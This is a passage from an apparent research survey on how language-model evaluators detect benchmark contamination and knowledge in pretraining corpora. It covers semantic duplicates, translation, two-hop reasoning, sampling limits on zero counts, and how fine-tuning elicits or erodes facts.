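A base model may name Florence as Dante's birthplace even though a search of its pretraining corpus for the two names finds nothing. The simplest explanation is that a page states the fact in other words, for example by calling the author of the *Inferno* a native of the Tuscan capital. The model may also have inferred the answer from two separate pages, or learned it from text that was in another language or that the search did not cover. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have learned the fact in pretraining.

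Developers have the same difficulty when they try to remove benchmark questions from training text. For the K2-Horizon family of open models, developers searched the training text for eight-token runs that also appear in benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that contamination was rare, but also that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

### Semantic duplicates in OLMo 3's training text

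Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such scans miss by searching OLMo 3's training text for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. They counted a passage as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test question. The passage's problem can be more general, as long as the same algorithm solves both. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the matching passage uses a function that calls itself, so the two share almost no lines.

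The search covered four benchmarks: CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MBPP (short Python tasks), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (murder mysteries). It had four steps:

1. The researchers took a random 1 percent of the pretraining and midtraining mixes, and all the data used to turn the base model into OLMo 3 Instruct.
2. They converted every passage and every test question into a vector. This took about two days on eight H100 processors, so the full pretraining mix would have taken about six months.
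3. For each CodeForces and MBPP question, they took 100 passages from the most similar 0.1 percent of each of the five datasets.
4. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each passage was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it accepted.

Every MBPP question and 75.9 percent of the CodeForces questions had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers ran standard decontamination methods on these duplicate pairs. The most effective method, which looks for shared runs of 50 characters, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6 percent of the MBPP pairs. These pairs had already passed Ai2's filtering, so the methods would probably remove a somewhat larger share from an unfiltered corpus.

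The MBPP result is very solid, because about 40 percent of the passages sampled from the most similar 0.1 percent were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. One accepted passage is enough for a question to count, and the judges read up to 500 passages per question. If they wrongly accepted only 0.3 percent of passages, and their errors were independent, the share of questions with at least one false match would be

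1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

even if the corpus contained no duplicates at all. Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 pairs by hand, which is too few to rule out an error rate that low. Other errors made the figure too low. The first judge missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covers the other, and the search left out 99 percent of the pretraining text. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28.4 percent of questions, and that figure is much less exposed to accumulated false matches.

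The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's test questions in OLMo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since corrected this. A search limited to the pretraining mix could have missed these copies. They found no duplicates for MuSR.

Yoneda and colleagues used SoftMatcha 2, which looks for similar words in a similar order, and found only 29 leaked questions that an exact search had missed. They divided each question into overlapping runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80 percent of the runs had a close match in FineWeb-Edu. They then checked the flagged questions by hand.

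One of the 29 was an exam question with a sentence to complete about how charges flow in a direct current. The corpus contained almost the same sentence, ending with the answer, "in one direction". Another question was to find the larger of two numbers that add up to 25 and differ by 11. The corpus had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. SoftMatcha 2 probably wouldn't match the two programs for flattening a list, because they perform the same task with different code. How much hidden duplication researchers find therefore depends heavily on how they search and what they count as a duplicate.

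### Training on duplicates of half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They split three of the benchmarks in half at random and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from this "seen" half, on those from the unseen half, and on a related benchmark as a control:

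| Fine-tuning data | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories with the same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
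| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. If the model had mainly memorised particular mysteries, it would have improved more on the seen half. It seems instead to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, or to imitate Claude's way of working through one. A search of the fine-tuning data for a question from the unseen half would have found no duplicate, even though the training had made the model better at answering it.

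The other results are less clear. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and a version that also shuffled the clues and substituted new categories lowered accuracy to about 28 percent. The 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

The researchers call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their controls are too weak to establish that a gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks. OLMo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24 percent. TrueDetective may be too hard to show a real improvement in solving mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, so a model could get better at logic puzzles without getting better at ARC-Challenge.

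HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, is the best match of the three controls. The model's HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points after it was trained on semantic duplicates of MBPP, so in that case it seems to have improved at programming more generally.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic number of duplicates. Since 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of passages were duplicates in the case of MBPP, they estimated the natural rate as

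0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates of each test question per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training after replacing 500 of the examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes over the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half. For OLMo 3, part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse, falling from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes.

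This is good evidence that a modest number of semantic duplicates can raise scores on questions without duplicates. It doesn't show that OLMo 3's own MuSR score is too high, because the rate came from simple Python tasks and the search found no MuSR duplicates. Duplicates scattered through trillions of tokens may also have less effect than the same number in a short fine-tuning run.

### Answers put together from two facts

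A model can sometimes answer a question by combining facts from separate pages, even if no single page in its corpus states the answer in any wording. For example, one page may say that Nikola Tesla died at 86, and another that radon has atomic number 86. Together they show which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, but a search for pages that mention both Tesla and radon might find nothing relevant. Researchers call a question like this a two-hop question, because the model needs the first fact to find the second.

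If a model can write out its reasoning, it can recall the facts one at a time. Answering immediately is much harder, but recent models have improved at it. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without the numbers, it answered 46 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are much too high, because users can't switch off its reasoning and the test may have failed to detect some of it.

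The fully released models are smaller, and small models seem to be weak at combining facts. In a later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. The models therefore only had to combine facts, not recall them. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard type of language model, did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. OLMo 2 7B was trained on about four times as much text and may do better. Still, if a model of this size gives a correct one-word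 answer that a search can't explain, the answer is more likely to come from a reworded statement in the corpus than from combining two facts.

A model can also answer correctly without combining two facts. If a page mentions Tesla and radon together, the model may have learned that association directly. A researcher can search a public corpus for documents that mention both a question's starting point and its answer, and drop every question with a match. Correct answers to the remaining questions are much better evidence that the model combined two facts, although this filter can also miss reworded text.

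A model can also combine a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned invented facts through fine-tuning. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. Suppose a model learns in fine-tuning that an invented scholar was born in the same city as Dante, and already knows from pretraining that Dante was born in Florence. If it then gives the scholar's birthplace as Florence, a search for the scholar and Florence would find nothing in either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning data.

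Researchers can also check whether the answer follows from other facts in the corpus by listing those facts and searching for each one separately. For Dante's birthplace, these might include that his family lived in Florence or that he was baptised at San Giovanni, the city's baptistery. Finding these facts doesn't prove that the model combined them, but it means the researcher can't call the answer new.

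### Text that a model completes without having read it

It might seem that a model must have read a long passage if it can reproduce it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting passages and training again:

1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.
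2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, there were about 152,000.
3. They deleted these 50-token passages from the training text.
4. They trained a new model from the beginning on the remaining text and gave it the same openings.

When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the passages. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new model still completed about 1 percent.

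Liu and colleagues searched the original training text for the sources of a few randomly chosen passages that had survived the exact deletion, and found near-copies of every one. A famous quotation, for example, may appear on hundreds of pages with small differences in punctuation, so deleting one version leaves the others. The passages that survived the strict filter were more often predictable patterns, such as a list of Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that the models had composed any of the passages independently. A long exact completion is therefore still strong evidence that the model read something very similar, even when an exact search finds nothing.

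A model can also learn a passage from damaged copies of it. Liu and colleagues chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article, that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. They created up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned models on them. They replaced many of the tokens with random ones in some versions and randomly changed the case of letters in others, so that "This is a string" might become "THIS Is A stRing".

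After this training, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts word for word from versions in which half the tokens were random. The method worked less well when the researchers showed the models only short, separate chunks of the text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk report a similar result from pretraining. Their OLMo 2 model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences exactly, although none had appeared word for word in its training text.

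Few web pages look like these altered texts, but poor scans and automatic transcripts contain errors of the same kind. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, gives the example of a writer who suspects that a company has trained a model on his article. A court orders the company to hand over 10 trillion tokens of training text, and the writer searches it for his sentences. An exact search would miss a paraphrase, a copy with different capitalization or a Chinese translation.

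### Answers learned in another language

Translation can hide a test question even when the researcher searches the right data. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English exam questions and then added Arabic translations of the questions in MMLU's test set. With all the translations included, every model scored higher on the original English test:

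| Model | English MMLU, no Arabic test questions | English MMLU, all Arabic test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

The gains for Mistral and Llama are substantial. Gemma's result is weak evidence because guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The experiment also lacked a comparison with other Arabic exam questions, so some of the gains could come from extra practice at multiple choice. Abbas and colleagues also tried Min-K%++, which tests whether a text is unusually predictable to a model. It did no better than chance at identifying the English questions whose translations the models had trained on.

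*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) found that training on translated test questions raised English MMLU scores by 5 to 10 percent. The gains were larger when the questions were translated into French, German, Italian or Spanish than into Chinese, Japanese or Korean. In the multilingual study of OLMo-7B, the model similarly seemed to use facts learned in English to answer questions in other languages.

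For Dante, the obvious language to add is Italian, so the researcher would search for "Firenze" as well as "Florence". Names in another alphabet require a search for each spelling. Even a corpus described as English can contain foreign text, because language filters make mistakes and English pages quote other languages.

### How many copies a sample can miss

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1 percent of the pretraining mix because embedding all of it would have taken too long. Suppose that *k* documents state a fact and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being in the sample. The probability that the sample contains none of them is

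0.99ᵏ

With 10 documents, this is 90 percent. With 100 it is still 37 percent. It falls below 5 percent only when

k > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so finding nothing rules out 299 or more documents at 95 percent confidence. For other sample sizes, the same calculation gives:

| Share of the corpus searched | Number of documents that a zero count rules out |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
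| 50% | 5 or more |
| 90% | 2 or more |

A model can learn many facts from fewer than 299 documents, so a zero count in a 1 percent sample can't show that a fact was too rare to learn. The researchers' statement that OLMo 3's corpus has no semantic duplicates of MuSR is also too strong. They searched all the Instruct model's fine-tuning data but only a 1 percent sample of the pretraining mix, which could still contain up to 298 duplicates. A single hit suggests about 100 matching documents in the whole corpus, but it is consistent with anything from about 3 to 557.

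The calculation assumes that the search recognises every relevant document in the sample. If its recall is 70 percent, the chance of finding any given relevant document falls from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, and a zero count rules out only 427 or more relevant documents. The calculation also assumes that the researcher sampled documents one by one. Sampling whole files can be much less reliable if the relevant documents are stored together. If all of them are in one file out of a hundred, a researcher who picks one file at random has a 99 percent chance of missing them, whether there are 10 or 10,000.

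### Measuring recall with planted passages

To measure recall, a researcher can add passages that state or imply the fact to a copy of the corpus, index it, and count how many the search finds. The model never trains on this copy, so the passages affect only the search. They should vary as real text does. If the fact is Dante's birthplace, some should use other names for him, some should have only "he" near the birthplace, some should be in Italian, and some should imply the fact without stating it. Someone other than the query writer should write the passages, because people tend to search for wordings they thought of themselves.

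The number of planted passages limits what the test can show. Even if the search finds every planted passage, the researcher must have planted at least 59 to conclude with 95 percent confidence that recall is above 95 percent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. If the researcher plants only ten and the search finds them all, recall could still be as low as 74 percent at the same confidence level.

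A single recall figure can mislead if the search always misses the same kind of passage. Suppose the search finds every passage that uses Dante's name and none that call him "the poet who wrote the *Inferno*". With equal numbers of each, measured recall is 50 percent. If misses were independent, the chance of missing five relevant documents would be only about 3 percent, but the search would miss all five if they used the second wording. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for each kind of passage.

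The test should use the index that the researcher will search. A search that keeps only the 100 closest results may easily find the planted passages in a small sample but miss them in the full index, where more of the other passages may rank higher. Researchers can also test a search on training data with documented insertions. For example, a researcher with a copy of Bordt and Pawelczyk's training data could measure how many of their paraphrases of invented texts a query finds. Planted text may still be easier to find than real text, particularly if a language model wrote it in clear, complete sentences.

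### Wording a claim of absence

"The corpus does not contain this fact" is almost never a justified claim. A researcher can instead report which text the search covered, which wordings and languages it allowed for, and how well it found passages that were known to be there. These are examples of claims that a search could support:

| Search and result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| An exact search of the whole pretraining mix finds nothing | "This wording does not appear in the pretraining mix." |
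| A search with 70 percent recall finds nothing in a random 1 percent of the mix | "At 95 percent confidence, fewer than 427 documents in the mix state the fact." |
| Name searches and embedding searches of all the training text find nothing | "We found no document that states the fact. The same searches found 57 of 60 planted passages." |
| A search finds two facts from which the answer follows, but no page that gives the answer | "We found no direct statement of the answer, but the corpus contains the facts needed to work it out." |

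When a test question measures a skill, researchers should also report whether they looked for semantic duplicates of other questions in the same benchmark. On MuSR, training on one half raised scores on the other half by about 20 points, so finding no match for a single question doesn't show that the model had no relevant practice.

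## What counts say about gains from fine-tuning

Suppose a search finds 40 pages that give Dante's birthplace, the base model can't name the city, and the fine-tuned model can. To interpret this, it would help to know how often fine-tuning enables a model to state a fact found on 40 pages, and how often it does so for a fact found on none. Few studies report these rates, because most research on prior knowledge and fine-tuning does not search a corpus. Some researchers instead test what the base model can answer, and others use a fact's popularity to estimate how often the model read it.

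### Facts the base model could and couldn't give

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, relied on a base-model test alone. Their model was Google's PaLM 2-S, whose corpus is not public. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", using ten prompts with different solved examples for each question. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four groups and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of them. The last column shows its accuracy on test questions that were not in the fine-tuning data:

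| Group | Base model's answers | Share of dataset | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | 1.8% |

Because the test facts were new to the fine-tuning, the model had to draw on pretraining or guess. For weakly known facts, the correct answer had never been its most probable one, and after fine-tuning it was for about one in seven. But the model gave hardly any of the facts that it had failed to produce in 170 attempts. If the test set has the same shares as the dataset, those facts contribute only

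0.36 × 1.8 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

to an overall accuracy of 43.5 percent. For this model, repeated sampling was a good guide to what supervised fine-tuning could elicit. Yang and colleagues recovered more hidden answers than this with reinforcement learning, though from different models and questions.

The test can't show why the model lacked the unknown facts. The pretraining corpus may never have contained them, or it may have contained them in a few passages that the model didn't retain.

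Unknown facts also matter when they are in the fine-tuning data. The model learned them much more slowly than known ones. At the point where its accuracy on other questions peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. With longer training, the model learned them too, and it began to give wrong answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this formula to the test accuracy, in percent:

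accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the training examples are known and the model has learned only those, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 ≈ 40.6 percent. Once the model has also learned the unknown half, accuracy falls to about 36.4 percent. Longer training alone doesn't explain the loss, because models trained only on known examples lost almost no accuracy after 50 passes. The loss could be much larger. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, the model answered just 55.8 percent of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4 percent after training on highly known facts.

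### Forgetting, or losing access

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* treats these errors as forgetting. It also relies only on a test of the base model to decide which facts are known. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known well peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

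The researchers then looked for ways to avoid the loss. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy at 93 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new facts. A method called self-distillation worked better. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning.

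The model might forget old facts because it runs out of room, because it learns to answer questions without knowing the answers, or because new facts disturb old ones that it represents in a similar way. To compare these explanations, the researchers invented places and varied their names. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Lack of room and a habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that similar names interfere with each other.

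Some of the lost facts may still be in the model. In Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), *From Parameters to Prompts*, the researchers fine-tuned models on known or unknown facts, again judged by testing the base model, and tried different prompts afterwards. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Prompt | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
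| EntityQuestions | Question only | 28.3% | 40.3% | 12 |
| EntityQuestions | With solved examples and reasoning | 41.6% | 43.5% | 2 |
| PopQA | Question only | 31.3% | 36.8% | 6 |
| PopQA | With solved examples and reasoning | 39.8% | 38.8% | −1 |
| MMLU | Question only | 34.9% | 37.5% | 3 |
| MMLU | With solved examples and reasoning | 54.8% | 67.6% | 13 |

On the first two tests, a better prompt removed nearly all the difference, so training on unknown facts had not erased the other facts from the model. The comparison slightly favors that model, because Gong and colleagues reported whichever prompt worked best for it. On MMLU the gap grew, and they could not fully explain why.

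A change in the overall score combines facts that fine-tuning elicited with facts that it made harder to produce. A researcher should count the questions that went from wrong to right separately from those that went from right to wrong. If a model stops answering "Florence" after fine-tuning, it is worth asking again with a few solved examples in the prompt before concluding that the model has lost the fact.

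### Popular facts make better training examples

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) ranked questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for corpus counts. They ranked history questions from MMLU by the base model's loss, which tests the base model rather than the corpus. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the more obscure half of the questions.

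Fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data gave higher accuracy on new questions, by 7 points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. The advantage was small for the most popular test questions and grew when the test included less popular ones. Fine-tuning on well-known facts may therefore be better even when the model will be asked about obscure ones.

Ghosal and colleagues think that obscure examples teach the model a shortcut. One training question asks for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, a little-known actor. If the model has stored almost nothing about him, the easiest way to get the answer right is to learn that the answer to occupation questions is often "actor". The model then relies less on names and more on the type of question. This makes it worse at questions about other people, including those it learned something about in pretraining.

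They proved that this can happen in a very simple model with a single attention layer. In that model, the change in the attention that names receive after training on one fact is proportional to

s_rel − p_rel

where s_rel measures how much the name helps to predict the correct answer and p_rel measures how much the wording of the question helps. For an obscure fact the difference can be negative. The update then reduces attention to the names in all questions of that type, since they share the same wording. The model gets a fact wrong when

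attention to the name ≤ d ÷ S

Here d is a constant and S, called salience, is how strongly the model stored the fact. Weakly stored facts therefore fail first. Under certain assumptions, S is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining, which connects corpus counts to the results of fine-tuning.

Real models have many layers, but two checks support the explanation. In the first, the researchers chose training questions whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and tested the models only on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 percent after training on obscure ones. The two training sets had the same kinds of question and the same answers, so question type and answer choice can't explain the difference. In the second, they measured attention in Llama and found that the model trained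 on obscure subjects did attend less to names. They did not change the attention directly to see whether accuracy recovered.

The LMEnt results showed that popularity is an imperfect substitute for a count, but Ghosal and colleagues also trained small models on artificial facts whose frequencies they controlled. Every fact in the fine-tuning data had appeared in pretraining, and the models could complete all of them in their original form. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts still gave about 10 points more than fine-tuning on the least frequent, though the gap shrank with longer pretraining. Someone studying a real model should therefore count passages for the fine-tuning facts as well as the test facts, because even when a corpus states every fine-tuning fact, results can differ greatly depending on how often it states them.

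### Searching OLMo 2's corpus for fine-tuning examples

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched a corpus after first measuring how many fine-tuning examples a model fails to learn. After training, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question and asked the model five times. They counted an example as unlearned if fewer than 20 percent of the answers were correct, which with five attempts means none. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of examples were unlearned. The true share could be higher, because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five attempts right 76 percent of the time.

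To see whether the missing knowledge was in the pretraining text, they compared 35,000 fine-tuning items with OLMo 2's corpus in three steps:

1. They chose keywords for the subject of each fine-tuning dataset and used Elasticsearch to retrieve the 100,000 most relevant snippets of text.
2. An embedding model selected the snippets closest in meaning to each item.
3. GPT judged whether these snippets contained the same knowledge and, if they did, whether they contradicted the item.

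| Type of fine-tuning data | No counterpart found | Counterpart conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| General ability | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| Multilingual | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| All items together | 19.3% | 14.5% |

The 27.4 percent figure for professional knowledge probably overestimates what the corpus lacks. OLMo 2's training text has about 3.2 billion documents, so 100,000 snippets are a tiny part of it. The keywords also described whole datasets instead of single items, so a page about one rare disease could easily rank below 100,000 more general pages about medicine. Xue and colleagues don't estimate recall or describe any human check of GPT's judgments in this search.

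The search may also have covered the wrong text, because the paper describes the corpus as Dolma, with 5 trillion tokens, but Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 7B on the smaller OLMo-mix-1124. A separate problem with the conflict rate is that one outdated page is enough to contradict an item, even if many other pages in the corpus agree with it.

Even with a perfect search, these figures would not show that a gap in the corpus makes an example harder to learn. That would require knowing how many items without a counterpart also stayed unlearned, and Xue and colleagues report the two rates separately. If 19.3 percent of items had no counterpart, 15.3 percent stayed unlearned, and the two were unrelated, about 3 percent of items would fall in both groups. A much larger overlap would be evidence of a link. Xue and colleagues also sorted the unlearned examples by likely cause and attributed 18.7 percent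 of them to missing knowledge, but they judged this by testing the base model rather than by searching the corpus.

The researchers' best causal evidence comes from Qwen and Llama 2 models, whose pretraining corpora are not public. They collected about 20 documents on each piece of missing knowledge, continued pretraining the models on these documents mixed with ordinary text, and then fine-tuned them. For medical questions, the share of missing knowledge that the model acquired rose from 65.3 to 82.1 percent. Extending fine-tuning from two passes to ten instead raised it only to 66.8 percent. This suggests that background knowledge helps a model learn from fine-tuning examples, although some of the new documents may have contained the answers.

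For OLMo 2, the same treatment lowered scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.2 to 8.1 percent. The paper's main text describes an improvement, but its detailed results show these drops. They were generally larger where the search had found more knowledge missing. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new information. OLMo 2 was the only model whose corpus they could search, and its results don't support the idea that filling the gaps raises scores.

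### Fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. They tested each checkpoint before fine-tuning, with four solved examples in the prompt, and again afterwards. They did not search the corpus.

The datasets fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint. On others, the base model never improved during pretraining, but fine-tuning brought large gains at every checkpoint. These included MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles.

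In the second group of tasks, later checkpoints scored higher on MNLI after fine-tuning than earlier ones did, although their scores before fine-tuning were the same. The scores after fine-tuning kept rising until about step 424,000 of pretraining. Pretraining must have given the model something useful for MNLI that the base-model test did not detect, so fine-tuning did not teach the task from nothing.

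The comparison between the two groups is less certain, because their training differed. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned the model for MNLI on 6,000 MNLI examples, but for HellaSwag they used a general set of instructions. A model would naturally gain more from training on the task itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is in the group that improved even though the model had only the general training for it.

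Sun and Dredze also used information from Dolma's developers to consider whether test data had leaked into the corpus. MNLI and XSum were more likely to have leaked, but those were the tasks on which the base model made no progress. If they did leak, finding their test data in Dolma would have given a misleading idea of what the base model could do.

### Reinforcement learning with a known pretraining mix

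Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, chose the pretraining text themselves, so they did not need to search it. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, using OLMo's code and public mathematics datasets. Three of the datasets consisted of solved problems in recognisable styles. TinyGSM's solutions are in simple Python, OpenMathInstruct1's are in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell which dataset a model's answer resembled.

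They then applied reinforcement learning on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested the models on its separate test questions. A 150-million-parameter model that began with a mixture of styles soon answered almost entirely in the style of TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose most during that change. Its chance of getting a problem right at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. Much of the gain therefore came from the model using one familiar method more consistently.

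The amount of relevant text also mattered. Zhao and colleagues included one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM in the pretraining mix. Models with more copies were more accurate after reinforcement learning, and the model with the most copies gained the most from it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the amount themselves, though extra copies probably also meant more pretraining overall, which could account for part of the difference. TinyGSM is also unusually close to the test, since its creators generated it from GSM8K's training questions. A search would find a great many semantic duplicates of the questions used for reinforcement learning.

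The style a model used after fine-tuning was hard to predict from counts or from the base model's answers. One model, with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining mix, at first gave 62 percent of its answers in that dataset's style and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, but it switched to TinyGSM's. Another, with eight copies, began with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style and became less accurate than the first. A 1-billion-parameter model ended up answering mostly in ordinary language, its least common style at the start, although a smaller model trained on the same data ended up using TinyGSM's style.

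*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, so the variety of that data matters as well as the amount. These findings concern ways of solving problems, and they don't show that reinforcement learning brings out a fact like Dante's birthplace more easily when the corpus repeats it more often.

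### Few studies combine all three measurements

Answering the question about Dante's 40 pages requires corpus counts for individual facts, a test of the base model on the same facts, and results after fine-tuning on facts that were not in the training data. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) come close to this in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They counted how many documents in Dolma's Wikipedia section name each of 100 people and places, half frequent and half less so. They then continued training OLMo 7B Instruct on recent versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages and asked it ten questions about each person or place after every pass.

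Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the model briefly learned about frequent names and then forgot, and that it hardly learned about rarer ones. But with the training method that worked best, the average score rose from 49 to 56 percent for frequent names and from 33 to 42 percent for rarer ones, so the rarer names gained slightly more. They consider a name learned once its score reaches 60 percent. Frequent names start closer to that threshold, so the same gain brings more of them up to it. In this experiment, frequency predicted how much the model knew at the start better than it predicted the average gain.

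The design also leaves out the rarest facts, because even the less frequent names appear in at least 1,000 documents. The counts measure how often the names appear, not how often the facts in the questions are stated. The model trained on the pages that contained the answers, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning would elicit facts that were missing from the new training data.

Other studies lack a different part. He and colleagues compared Dolma counts with the answers of instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, but without the base models' answers one can't tell what the tuning changed. Kusuma and colleagues searched the Pile for each question and fine-tuned Pythia, but their aim was to teach it when to say "I don't know". The table compares the studies that measured a model before and after further training:

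| Study | Evidence about the pretraining text | Test before training | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | None | 170 answers per question | New questions |
| *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* | None | Repeated questions | Known facts left out of training |
| Gong and colleagues | None | Questions with solved examples | New questions |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Popularity; exact frequencies only for artificial facts | Loss, for MMLU | New questions |
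| Xue and colleagues | Search of retrieved snippets | Multiple-choice questions | Training examples and benchmarks |
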